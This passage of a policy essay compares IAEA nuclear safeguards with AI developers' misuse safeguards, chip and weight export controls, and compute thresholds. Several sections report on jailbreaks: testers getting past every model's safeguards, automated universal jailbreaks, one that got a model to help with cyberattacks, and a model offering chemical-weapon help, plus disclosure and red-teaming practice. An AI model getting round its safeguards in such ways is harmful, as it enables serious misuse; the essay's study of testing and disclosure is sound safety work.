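The government first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency design information about the factory. It must also run a national accounting system that measures what arrives, what leaves and what remains. The factory keeps operating records, and inspectors compare them with the government's reports to the agency.

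Inspectors then visit to take their own measurements and samples, put seals on containers and install cameras. Routine inspections cover only agreed points through which material should flow, but the agency can ask for a special inspection if it finds the state's explanations inadequate. Where an Additional Protocol is in force, inspectors can usually go to other relevant places on 24 hours' notice, and sometimes two hours'. A state can object to a particular inspector. If it keeps objecting, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, on which member states sit.

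Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state, and the scope of that conclusion depends on how much the agency could see. The IAEA Bulletin's *IAEA safeguards* (2016) reports that inspectors carried out 2,118 inspections in 2015. For 67 states the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 106 with comprehensive agreements, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, either because it had not finished looking for undeclared activity or because the state had no Additional Protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency has since stopped drawing conclusions for the 15 states that still use an old form of exemption for small quantities.

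If something looks wrong, the agency asks the state to clarify and, if the answers do not satisfy it, reports its concerns to the Board (UNIDIR, 2020). Under the model agreement, the Board can act without proof that anyone diverted material if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", but the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council, as happened with Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993, according to the US Department of Energy (2021).

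Referral is less automatic than this sequence implies. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, the meaning of "non-compliance" was still in dispute more than 35 years after the agency adopted the model agreement. The agency had been inconsistent in how it reported violations by Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt, and Iran tried to exploit the differences.

The model agreement states the aim of safeguards as "timely detection" of diversion, and deterrence through the risk of getting caught. The IAEA does not lock anything up at any point in this cycle, so a government determined to take plutonium out of its own store can do so. The safeguards have worked if the world finds out soon enough to respond.

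### A developer's safeguards cycle

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025. The guidance defines misuse safeguards as "technical interventions implemented by frontier AI developers" to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

A developer following the guidance starts with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the system and how. It turns a rule for users ("you may not use the model for cyberattacks") into a requirement for itself ("our safeguards must prevent this"). It then lists its protections. Some are built into the system, such as refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. Others control access, for example by closing the accounts of people who break the rules. A third group keeps the first two working as attackers learn.

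Developers generally use several layers of safeguards so that the failure of one does not leave the system unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy "defence-in-depth". According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 combined refusals, classifiers and action against accounts.

The British guidance leaves out protection against model theft, which companies treat as a main task alongside preventing misuse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of the first three company frameworks, found that each paired security for model weights with measures for deployment. The versions of Anthropic's policy that governed the ASL-3 decision set a "Deployment Standard" against misuse and a "Security Standard" against theft. To meet the Deployment Standard, the company had to map the threats, build layered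 defences, have its own testers attack them and show that it could repair a breach quickly.

Testers then try to get past the protections, which is called red-teaming. The Institute recommends that third parties either gather this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The developer then decides whether the evidence is good enough for release. OpenAI staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists the identified routes to severe harm, the protection against each, how well it performed and the remaining risk. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report, with outside experts contributing "as needed", and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. Anthropic's policy in 2025 gave that decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer.

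The AI Security Institute has tried to make this last step less of a private judgement, though its efforts do not give it a veto. It suggests that developers show their reasoning to relevant third parties and publish a version with sensitive details removed. In May 2025, the Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* added a worked example of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

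### Who checks, and who is under suspicion

| | IAEA safeguards | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs them | The IAEA and its member states, in an agreement with the inspected state | The developer |
| Who operates them | IAEA inspectors, using the state's accounts and their own measurements | The developer |
| Who checks the result | The IAEA's staff, then its Board | The developer, often with outside testers |
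| Whom they guard against | The inspected state | Users and thieves |
| What follows failure | Questions, a Board finding and possible referral to the Security Council | Usually a repair by the developer; in June 2026, a government order |

The fourth row matters most. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024), a long study of how the IAEA's concepts developed, describes how inspectors plan for the ways a plant operator might hide a theft, for instance within normal measurement error. Nuclear safeguards therefore treat the people who run the plant as suspects. With AI safeguards, the developer helps do the guarding and the suspects are its customers and anyone who might break in, so even perfect AI safeguards would give a government no information about what a company does with its own model.

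The two systems are closer on the third row than their names suggest. Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own staff attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That is serious outside testing, but the testers lack the standing of IAEA inspectors. A state under a comprehensive agreement has to let the IAEA in, and the agency reports its conclusion to a board that the state does not control.

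Company frameworks do little to fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and gave seven a zero for internal auditor involvement, a weaker requirement than outside inspection. It concludes that the frameworks make more sense as internal risk management tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

Uninvited researchers who find a flaw have even less standing than invited testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that when a researcher discovers a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, the developer grades its severity, often by unpublished criteria. The bounty schemes for CBRN flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic bind participants to secrecy. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that its model would give detailed help with a chemical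 weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them consistently and warn every affected company. Their precedent is the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It suits AI safeguards better than the IAEA does, because a jailbreak is much more like a software bug than like missing plutonium. Outsiders often find it first, it may affect several companies' products, and the urgent task is to repair it.

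Governments can still react to a failed AI safeguard as though it were a breach of national security. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

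The order was harsher and faster than anything in the IAEA's procedure. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, whereas the IAEA's Board has to hear a state's reassurances before it reports a failure to verify. A dangerous jailbreak can spread in hours, which is a reason to move quickly, but the government was using export-control powers, and nobody had agreed in advance how bad a bypass had to be to justify a shutdown. Afterwards Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, and opened a reporting channel that does not require secrecy agreements.

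### How well AI safeguards hold

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best-defended models had become much harder to break for some kinds of malicious request. Expert testers needed about forty times as much effort against one model as against another released six months earlier. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

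Its later results are mixed too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces "universal" jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks work across many kinds of harmful request. In October it reported on a different safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models that anyone can download. The filtering was effective and selective, but it might not survive further training by someone who had the model. That weakness matters more for downloadable models, because their developers cannot monitor users or close their accounts.

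A user's protection also depends heavily on which company's model they choose. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), published by the non-profit FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, estimated that the cost of reliably breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. Within a week, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

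A statement that AI safeguards "held" should therefore say how much effort the testers spent and when they did the testing. IAEA inspectors similarly report that they looked and "found no indication" of a violation. But the agency matches its conclusion to the access it had, whereas readers of a company's safety report often cannot tell how hard the testers tried.

### Does the double meaning mislead anyone?

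The best evidence of confusion comes from the nuclear field. Bytchkov and Carlson write that "safeguards" is the most common term in their field but still has no clear definition, and that outsiders connect it with preventing accidents or theft and assume its meaning is obvious. They offer no survey or incident as support, but they know the field well and the mistake is easy to make.

Bytchkov and Carlson describe the mistake of reading "IAEA safeguards" and imagining guards and fences, which are much closer to what AI companies mean by "safeguards." If they are right, people misread the nuclear term rather than the AI one, contrary to the usual worry that "AI safeguards" will make them imagine inspectors. A newspaper reader who takes a chatbot's safeguards to be the company's own protections has understood correctly.

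The risk of confusing the meanings is greater in writing that compares AI with nuclear governance. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, warns of AI developing "without strong safeguards", then mentions "safeguards against nuclear proliferation", and later counts the moral taboo on nuclear weapons as a safeguard. These three uses refer to different things. This doesn't undermine his argument, which is about rivalry between great powers and does not depend on the word, but a reader could still conclude that AI needs more of something nuclear governance already has.

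There is no well-documented case of a government or company acting on the wrong meaning. In the Fable 5 dispute, officials and Anthropic both used "safeguards" to mean the model's protections, and disagreed about how badly those had failed. The ambiguity would be more dangerous in a treaty. If two governments promised "effective safeguards" on their most capable models, one could think it had complied by improving its companies' filters while the other expected to send inspectors.

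Negotiators could prevent this by stating who does the checking. INFCIRC/153 assigns that job to the IAEA throughout. In the Seoul commitments, companies agree only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks.

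## Nonproliferation of chips and model weights

Anyone who has an AI model's weights can remove its safeguards, so some governments and writers want to control who gets the weights and the chips used to produce them. They often call this nonproliferation, after a strategy that worked for nuclear weapons under fairly unusual conditions. Few states had the bomb, building one took a material that is very hard to get, inspectors could usually tell a power programme from a weapons programme, and states that went without the bomb got something in return. Chips come closest to meeting these conditions, while weights barely meet them.

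### The nuclear conditions, applied to AI

Five states had tested a nuclear weapon by the time the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Many more actors already have advanced AI, most of them private. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. The chip industry is far more concentrated. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe a supply chain dominated by three companies. Nvidia in the United States leads in chip design, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

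That concentration is the basis for comparing chips with enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison because they think AI has no input that a group of suppliers can reliably withhold. Smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up in time, and better algorithms can replace some of the hardware. A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material however clever its designer is, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations. Chip controls can still slow a country down, even if it will eventually find a substitute.

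Model weights are much less suited to this kind of control. They are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in moments. Because the owner still has the original, an inventory would not reveal the theft.

Klyman and Piliero see the line between civilian and military use as a major difference between nuclear technology and AI. A power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, and US nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries rely on that fact. The partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Klyman and Piliero overstate how clear this line is, since France has extracted plutonium from civilian fuel for decades. Still, AI has no comparable line. The same model can help a chemist find a drug and help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. AI export rules therefore have to sort models and buyers by something other than purpose,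 and in January 2025 the US government chose the model's size and the buyer's location.

### The Framework for AI Diffusion

One week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It was probably the closest any government had come to a nonproliferation system for AI. American controls since October 2022 had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China and other countries of concern. The new rule required a licence to send such chips to any country, but exempted a large share of sales. The Bureau extended the requirement worldwide because, it said, Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

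| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 destinations, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No limit, though buyers had to certify how they would use them | No licence, subject to security conditions |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Quotas | Presumption of denial for local companies |
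| Countries of concern | States under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and also Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The quotas for the middle group had several levels. A university in India could have received about 1,700 advanced GPUs, the processors that developers use to train AI, in a year without a licence, but would have needed one for anything larger. The Bureau expected to approve such licences until the whole country had received the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs, and to refuse them after that. These round numbers come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The regulation set each country's quota through 2027 at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, or about 15,800 units for each of the 50,000 GPUs.

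A government could double its country's quota to 100,000 GPUs by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. A company could also apply for approved status in a particular country, which would have allowed it about 40,000 GPUs in early 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. In return, it had to meet detailed security standards and report its chips to the Bureau twice a year. A company from the middle group also needed its government to have an arrangement with the United States.

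The clearest evidence of the rule's purpose is that the Bureau set approved companies' quotas about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size of cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. An approved company also needed special permission to train a model above the rule's weight threshold in a middle-group country. American and allied cloud companies could build data centres in these countries, but could place no more than 7% of their computing power in any one of them and 25% in all of them combined. American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

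The control on weights was new. It covered closed models (those whose developers had not published the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also covered models that companies had trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The Bureau wanted to scrutinise every application because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might have the model's abilities permanently.

Developers could publish their weights freely, because the Bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. The control also did not apply to closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. Foreign customers could still use even the most advanced closed models through the developer's servers.

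Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but they never had to. A week before the deadline, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration had signalled that it intended to repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau then told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and promised to formally rescind and replace it. The department objected partly on diplomatic grounds, saying the rule would have relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status.

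### Nonproliferation without the word

The Bureau hardly used nuclear language. AGORA's copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), leaves out the technical control list and contains the word "nonproliferation" only in the name of a list of sanctioned parties. The Bureau's long introduction mentions the "proliferation" of AI models three times, apparently in the ordinary sense of spread. The Bureau preferred "diffusion", which suggests something that officials mean to manage and partly to encourage. American export regulations have a category of control called "nuclear nonproliferation", but the Bureau placed model weights under "regional stability" and anti-terrorism instead. The introduction also uses "diversion" often. IAEA inspectors use that word too, but export officials use it when controlled goods of any kind end up with the wrong buyer.

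The rule's logic is much closer to nuclear practice than its wording is. Under it, the United States would have withheld a scarce input, favoured the states it trusted and given more to those that accepted conditions. The rule resembles a nuclear regime more than many documents that mention one do, which makes it an awkward case for a study of borrowed language. The resemblance doesn't show that the drafters copied nuclear rules, because licences, approved buyers and assurances between governments are general tools of export control, which covers many goods besides nuclear equipment.

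The rule also offered a weaker version of the NPT's bargain. A country that stayed out of the race to train the largest models would have received chips, and more of them if its government cooperated. But the NPT gives its members a treaty right to civilian technology, while Washington could set and withdraw the chip quotas as it chose, and the United States promised no restraint of its own. Poland, a NATO ally, had no say in its quota, which was the same as that of countries with no American alliance.

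### Chip policy after the rescission

The older controls on sales to China remained in force after the rescission. For other countries, the United States turned to individual deals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The think tank CNAS (2025) had recommended such partnerships in the Gulf that July, with conditions to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also wanted the United States to help other countries get useful AI applications, to reduce their desire for frontier computing of their own. This resembles nuclear agreements in which a partner receives fuel and promises not to build an enrichment plant, although countries that rely on foreign AI applications have made no similar promise.

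The US then loosened its controls on China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review. This is hard to describe as nonproliferation, because a nuclear supplier may profit from selling a reactor but sells only on the condition that inspectors can follow the material, however much the buyer pays. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) recounts how Israel and Qatar joined Pax Silica, an American-led framework for chip and AI supply chains, within 48 hours of each other that January. The framework sorts countries into partners and others, much as the Diffusion rule did, but without published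 quotas.

By mid-2026 the US government was using export powers on models as well as chips. The June order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in some ways stricter than the Diffusion rule, which the administration had abandoned. The Diffusion rule let foreign customers use a closed model over the internet and let American companies share controlled weights with their own regular foreign employees. The June order allowed neither, and it showed that the government could restrict a model's spread without any published threshold or list of countries.

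### What the excluded would receive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explicitly includes nonproliferation in the plan it proposes for the United States. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They assume that the superpowers will all have advanced AI and will deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening sabotage. Nonproliferation is aimed at "terrorist groups and small pariah states", which they consider harder to deter.

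The main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. The chips could also transmit their location. The paper concentrates on hardware partly because studies found a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its benchmark scores.

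Hendrycks and his co-authors are less ambitious about weights. They want companies to protect them from terrorists and from insiders who might leak them on principle, but consider it implausible that companies could keep out a superpower's spies. Trying would take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about deliberate publication, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

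Hendrycks and colleagues credit the NPT with uniting the major powers to keep fissile material from terrorists. That is a strange reading of a treaty that is mainly a deal among states. The nonproliferation chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* has no equivalent of what the treaty offers states that forgo nuclear weapons. This omission makes sense for terrorists, but less so for the many countries that would have to buy chips under a licensing system they did not design. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to cooperate out of self-interest, as Russia did when it accepted American help in securing its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. That may be realistic about China, but it gives Brazil or Indonesia no particular reason to help.

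O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, comes closer to the nuclear bargain. He starts from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI for the world's security and prosperity. The promise to share benefits gives other countries a reason to join, and those that stay outside are denied chips. A government could in principle avoid this denial by joining and regulating its own developers.

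Much depends on what counts as a benefit. Cheap access to a model on American servers would be valuable to a poor country's hospitals, but the supplier could switch it off. Hatz also reports the objection that a club of advanced states would deepen the division between countries with the technology and those without it. Critics say the same of the nuclear regime. In a study Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that Washington and Beijing will reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what stability would mean.

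### How fast capability spreads

The gap between closed and open models is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts, because anyone with enough hardware can run an open model. In September 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models just one generation behind the cutting edge were free to download. In January 2025 the Bureau judged that the best open models were still weaker than the best closed ones, because developers had trained the open models with less computing power and companies with closed models kept better algorithms to themselves. The Bureau knew of no open model above its threshold of 10^26 operations.

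These judgements predate today's models, and neither gives a precise figure for the gap. Benchmark scores would give only a rough one, because they cover only some of what a model can do and outsiders cannot test unreleased models. One generation, which the Bureau put at about 12 months, is still short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and most states have never tested one.

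The size of the gap is not enough to show whether chip controls work, because nobody can observe how far Chinese developers would have got without the controls.

If open models trailed the frontier by only a few months, they would undermine a rule like the Diffusion framework in two ways. The Bureau meant its quotas to keep approved companies in the middle group about a year behind in their ability to train models, but those companies could download a model much closer to the frontier. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, and that threshold would keep rising as open models improved. With a three-month gap, the control on weights would protect only about three months of progress. The Bureau expected the threshold to rise, and said that controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

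Even then, chip controls would have some effect. A country that downloads the weights still needs hardware to run them, and a government that wants to run a million copies of a model at once needs a great deal of it. Denying chips would then mainly limit how much others can do with a capable model, rather than stop them from having one. That limit matters a lot in competition between states but little against a terrorist group, which may need only one copy.

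### The dispute over delay

Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear framework is fundamentally wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something unavailable elsewhere. They also argue that a nuclear weapon matters as soon as a state has one, even an old and crude one, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. If slightly older open models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, there is no small set of companies or chips left to control. They would rather improve existing institutions, and they include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization among the examples to follow.

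Horowitz and Kahn compare AI's contribution to weapons with that of physics doctorates, which governments do not regulate like weapons. This is one of the weaker parts of their case, because a doctorate takes years to earn and belongs to one person, while a million people can download the same model in a day. Their description of a cartel also leaves out the demand side of nuclear policy, including the norm against acquiring a bomb, which Robichaud stresses. Including it would strengthen their conclusion. No such norm exists for AI, and governments boast of their national models, so a supplier trying to limit the spread of AI has to act against nearly everyone's wishes.

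The main reply is that delay has value even if the technology spreads in the end. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended its Diffusion rule this way, saying that a staged release would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the most advanced weights spread worldwide. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain time, and say the policy question is what a government does with it. They object to the hope of locking the technology down, which the rule did not attempt to do.

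The point about gradual value also supports the case for delaying rivals. If the usefulness of AI rises steadily with performance, a rival that stays six months behind is at a disadvantage for as long as the gap lasts. With nuclear weapons, most of the benefit of delay disappears once the rival tests its first weapon.

How useful a delay is against misuse depends on how long defenders need. Six months is useful in cybersecurity because companies can use the best closed model to find flaws in their own software and release fixes before attackers can download an equally good one. In biological defence, developing a vaccine or getting every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders can take years, so a lead of a few months would help only if that work had started long before.

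## Counting chips and computation like nuclear material

Limits on chip exports don't delay anyone if buyers can secretly transfer the chips to others. Nuclear regulators have the same problem with plutonium and handle it through material accounting, which detects theft by comparing how much a plant should hold with how much its staff can find. Some writers want similar records for AI chips, and several laws single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but an accurate count reveals much less about what their owners are doing.

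### Balancing the books of a nuclear plant

Accounting starts by dividing a plant into "material balance areas". An area might be a storage vault or a processing line, and its boundary has to run where staff can measure everything that crosses it. At set intervals the staff also measure everything inside, which they call taking a physical inventory. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. In words, the equation in the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* is:

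MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Receipts include anything the area has produced, and shipments include measured waste. The part in brackets is the stock expected from the records. A vault that opens the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should close with 110 kg. If staff find 109 kg, the MUF is 1 kg.

The significance of that kilogram depends on the form of the material. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, MUF should be zero in an area that holds only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and any other result calls for an investigation. A plant that handles plutonium as liquid and powder will almost never get zero, because its instruments are imperfect and some material stays in the pipes. It may even appear to have gained plutonium. Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with the error they expect, which ranges from 0.2% at an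 enrichment plant to 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters. It is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are larger than the amount that ends up in a weapon. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

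The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming everything else was ready. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Under older IAEA guidance, quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in about the same time, but could take longer in a state where they had found no sign of undeclared activity.

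This is very hard at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and balances its accounts annually, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors cannot tell from the accounts alone whether that plutonium is missing or never existed. The 1% is one standard deviation, so for inspectors to have a 95% chance of catching a theft, while accepting a false alarm in 5% of honest years, the theft would have to be about 3.3 times as large, or roughly 260 kg.

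Closing the books monthly helps, since 1% of a month's output is under 7 kg. But if a scale always reads slightly high, the monthly errors add up to 80 kg again after a year. This is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

### A register with missing chips

Suppose a government registers 1,000,000 AI chips and cannot find 1% of them. If each of the 10,000 missing chips can perform 10^15 operations (FLOP) per second and runs at 40% of that speed, together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in several AI policy texts, in 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

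The 1% means something different in each calculation. At the plutonium plant it is measurement error, which even an honest operator cannot eliminate. Chips are items with serial numbers, so the MUF of a chip register should be zero. If 10,000 chips are missing, somebody has lost, stolen or failed to record them, and the register shows which ones. The government then has good reason to investigate, whereas inspectors at the plant might find an 80 kg gap and be unable to say that anything had happened.

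The time limits also seem less strict for chips, since 290 days is far longer than the week or so allowed for plutonium metal, but an annual stocktake would still come too late. Unlike plutonium, which is used up in a bomb, the missing chips could perform another 10^26 operations in the following 290 days.

Real losses have been far larger than 10,000 chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the speeds assumed above, that many chips running in one installation could perform 10^26 operations in less than a week. Nobody could have used them all this way, because they presumably went to many buyers over two years. Even so, a register that missed that many chips would have failed badly.

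### The thresholds in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26 to define a frontier model, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, used the 10^26 threshold too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties, though the developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

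| Text | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 per second for a computing cluster | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission, then testing and risk reduction | Binding; these duties began in August 2025 |
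| AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 operations | Export licences for closed model weights | Rescinded in November 2026 without ever being enforced |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties, which are heavier for large companies | Binding since January 2026 |

None of these numbers derives from the nuclear one. The IAEA bases its figure on how much material a weapon takes, while lawmakers appear to have based theirs on the models that existed. Outside estimates in 2023 put the computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The European figure therefore covered the strongest models already on sale, but the American one was high enough to cover only their successors. A true equivalent of 8 kg would be the least computation needed to train a model capable of causing some specific catastrophe, and there is no agreed figure for that.

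The two thresholds also have different purposes. When 8 kg of plutonium is missing, inspectors suspect that a state has broken a promise. A developer that passes the threshold of 10^26 operations has done nothing wrong but takes on more duties, as a company does when it hires enough staff to come under a labour law. AI policy has not borrowed the wording or the rules of its thresholds from nuclear safeguards, although officials in both systems use a physical quantity to decide where to look.

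The best defence of using computation to judge risk is that officials can measure it before a dangerous ability appears. A test of the finished model comes later and may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for the power to halt very large training runs worldwide, calls computation a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk.

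### A quantity that keeps moving

The most damaging objection to a fixed number comes from Kamel (2024), who argues in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a policy brief from Prague, that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target" because it depends on improvements in algorithms. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 a little over three years later. The 10,000 missing chips could then train it in 29 days instead of 290.

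There is also pressure to raise thresholds, because developers keep spending more on training and a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some that have become ordinary. A regulator who wants to supervise only the leading companies has to raise the threshold, but one who worries about a particular dangerous ability has to lower it, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

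The obvious remedy is to revise the threshold regularly. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament. They suggest lowering a threshold when a model matches an earlier one's performance with less computation. That would keep the threshold current but make it depend on capability tests, which they hoped to avoid using as the main trigger.

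A broader doubt is whether scale will continue to matter so much. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes the "Big Compute" paradigm as a set of scientific hypotheses and assumptions about where the technology is going, as well as a convenient basis for regulation. Regulators naturally like the paradigm because the factor it treats as most important is also the easiest to measure. Computation has predicted ability well so far, but regulators should have a second method ready in case that changes.

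### Who has to count chips

The United States has come closer to requiring reports on large installations than to tracking its chips continuously. Under the 2023 order, companies had to report the location of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is 100,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier. A cluster of the 10,000 missing chips would have been a tenth of the reportable size, although its owner would still have had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. These reporting requirements ended with the order, and the twice-yearly chip reports in the Diffusion rule never began.

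AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had "no reliable way" to know where chips would end up after the first export. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to reach China. This may catch a particular smuggler, but it does not account for exported chips as a whole.

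Most proposals for more systematic tracking combine a register of chips with a way of checking it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research institute IAPS, recommends joining a central chip registry to checks that measure signal delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can slow the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Frankfurt unless somebody has extracted the secret key that identifies it. IAPS thinks companies could do this cheaply in software.

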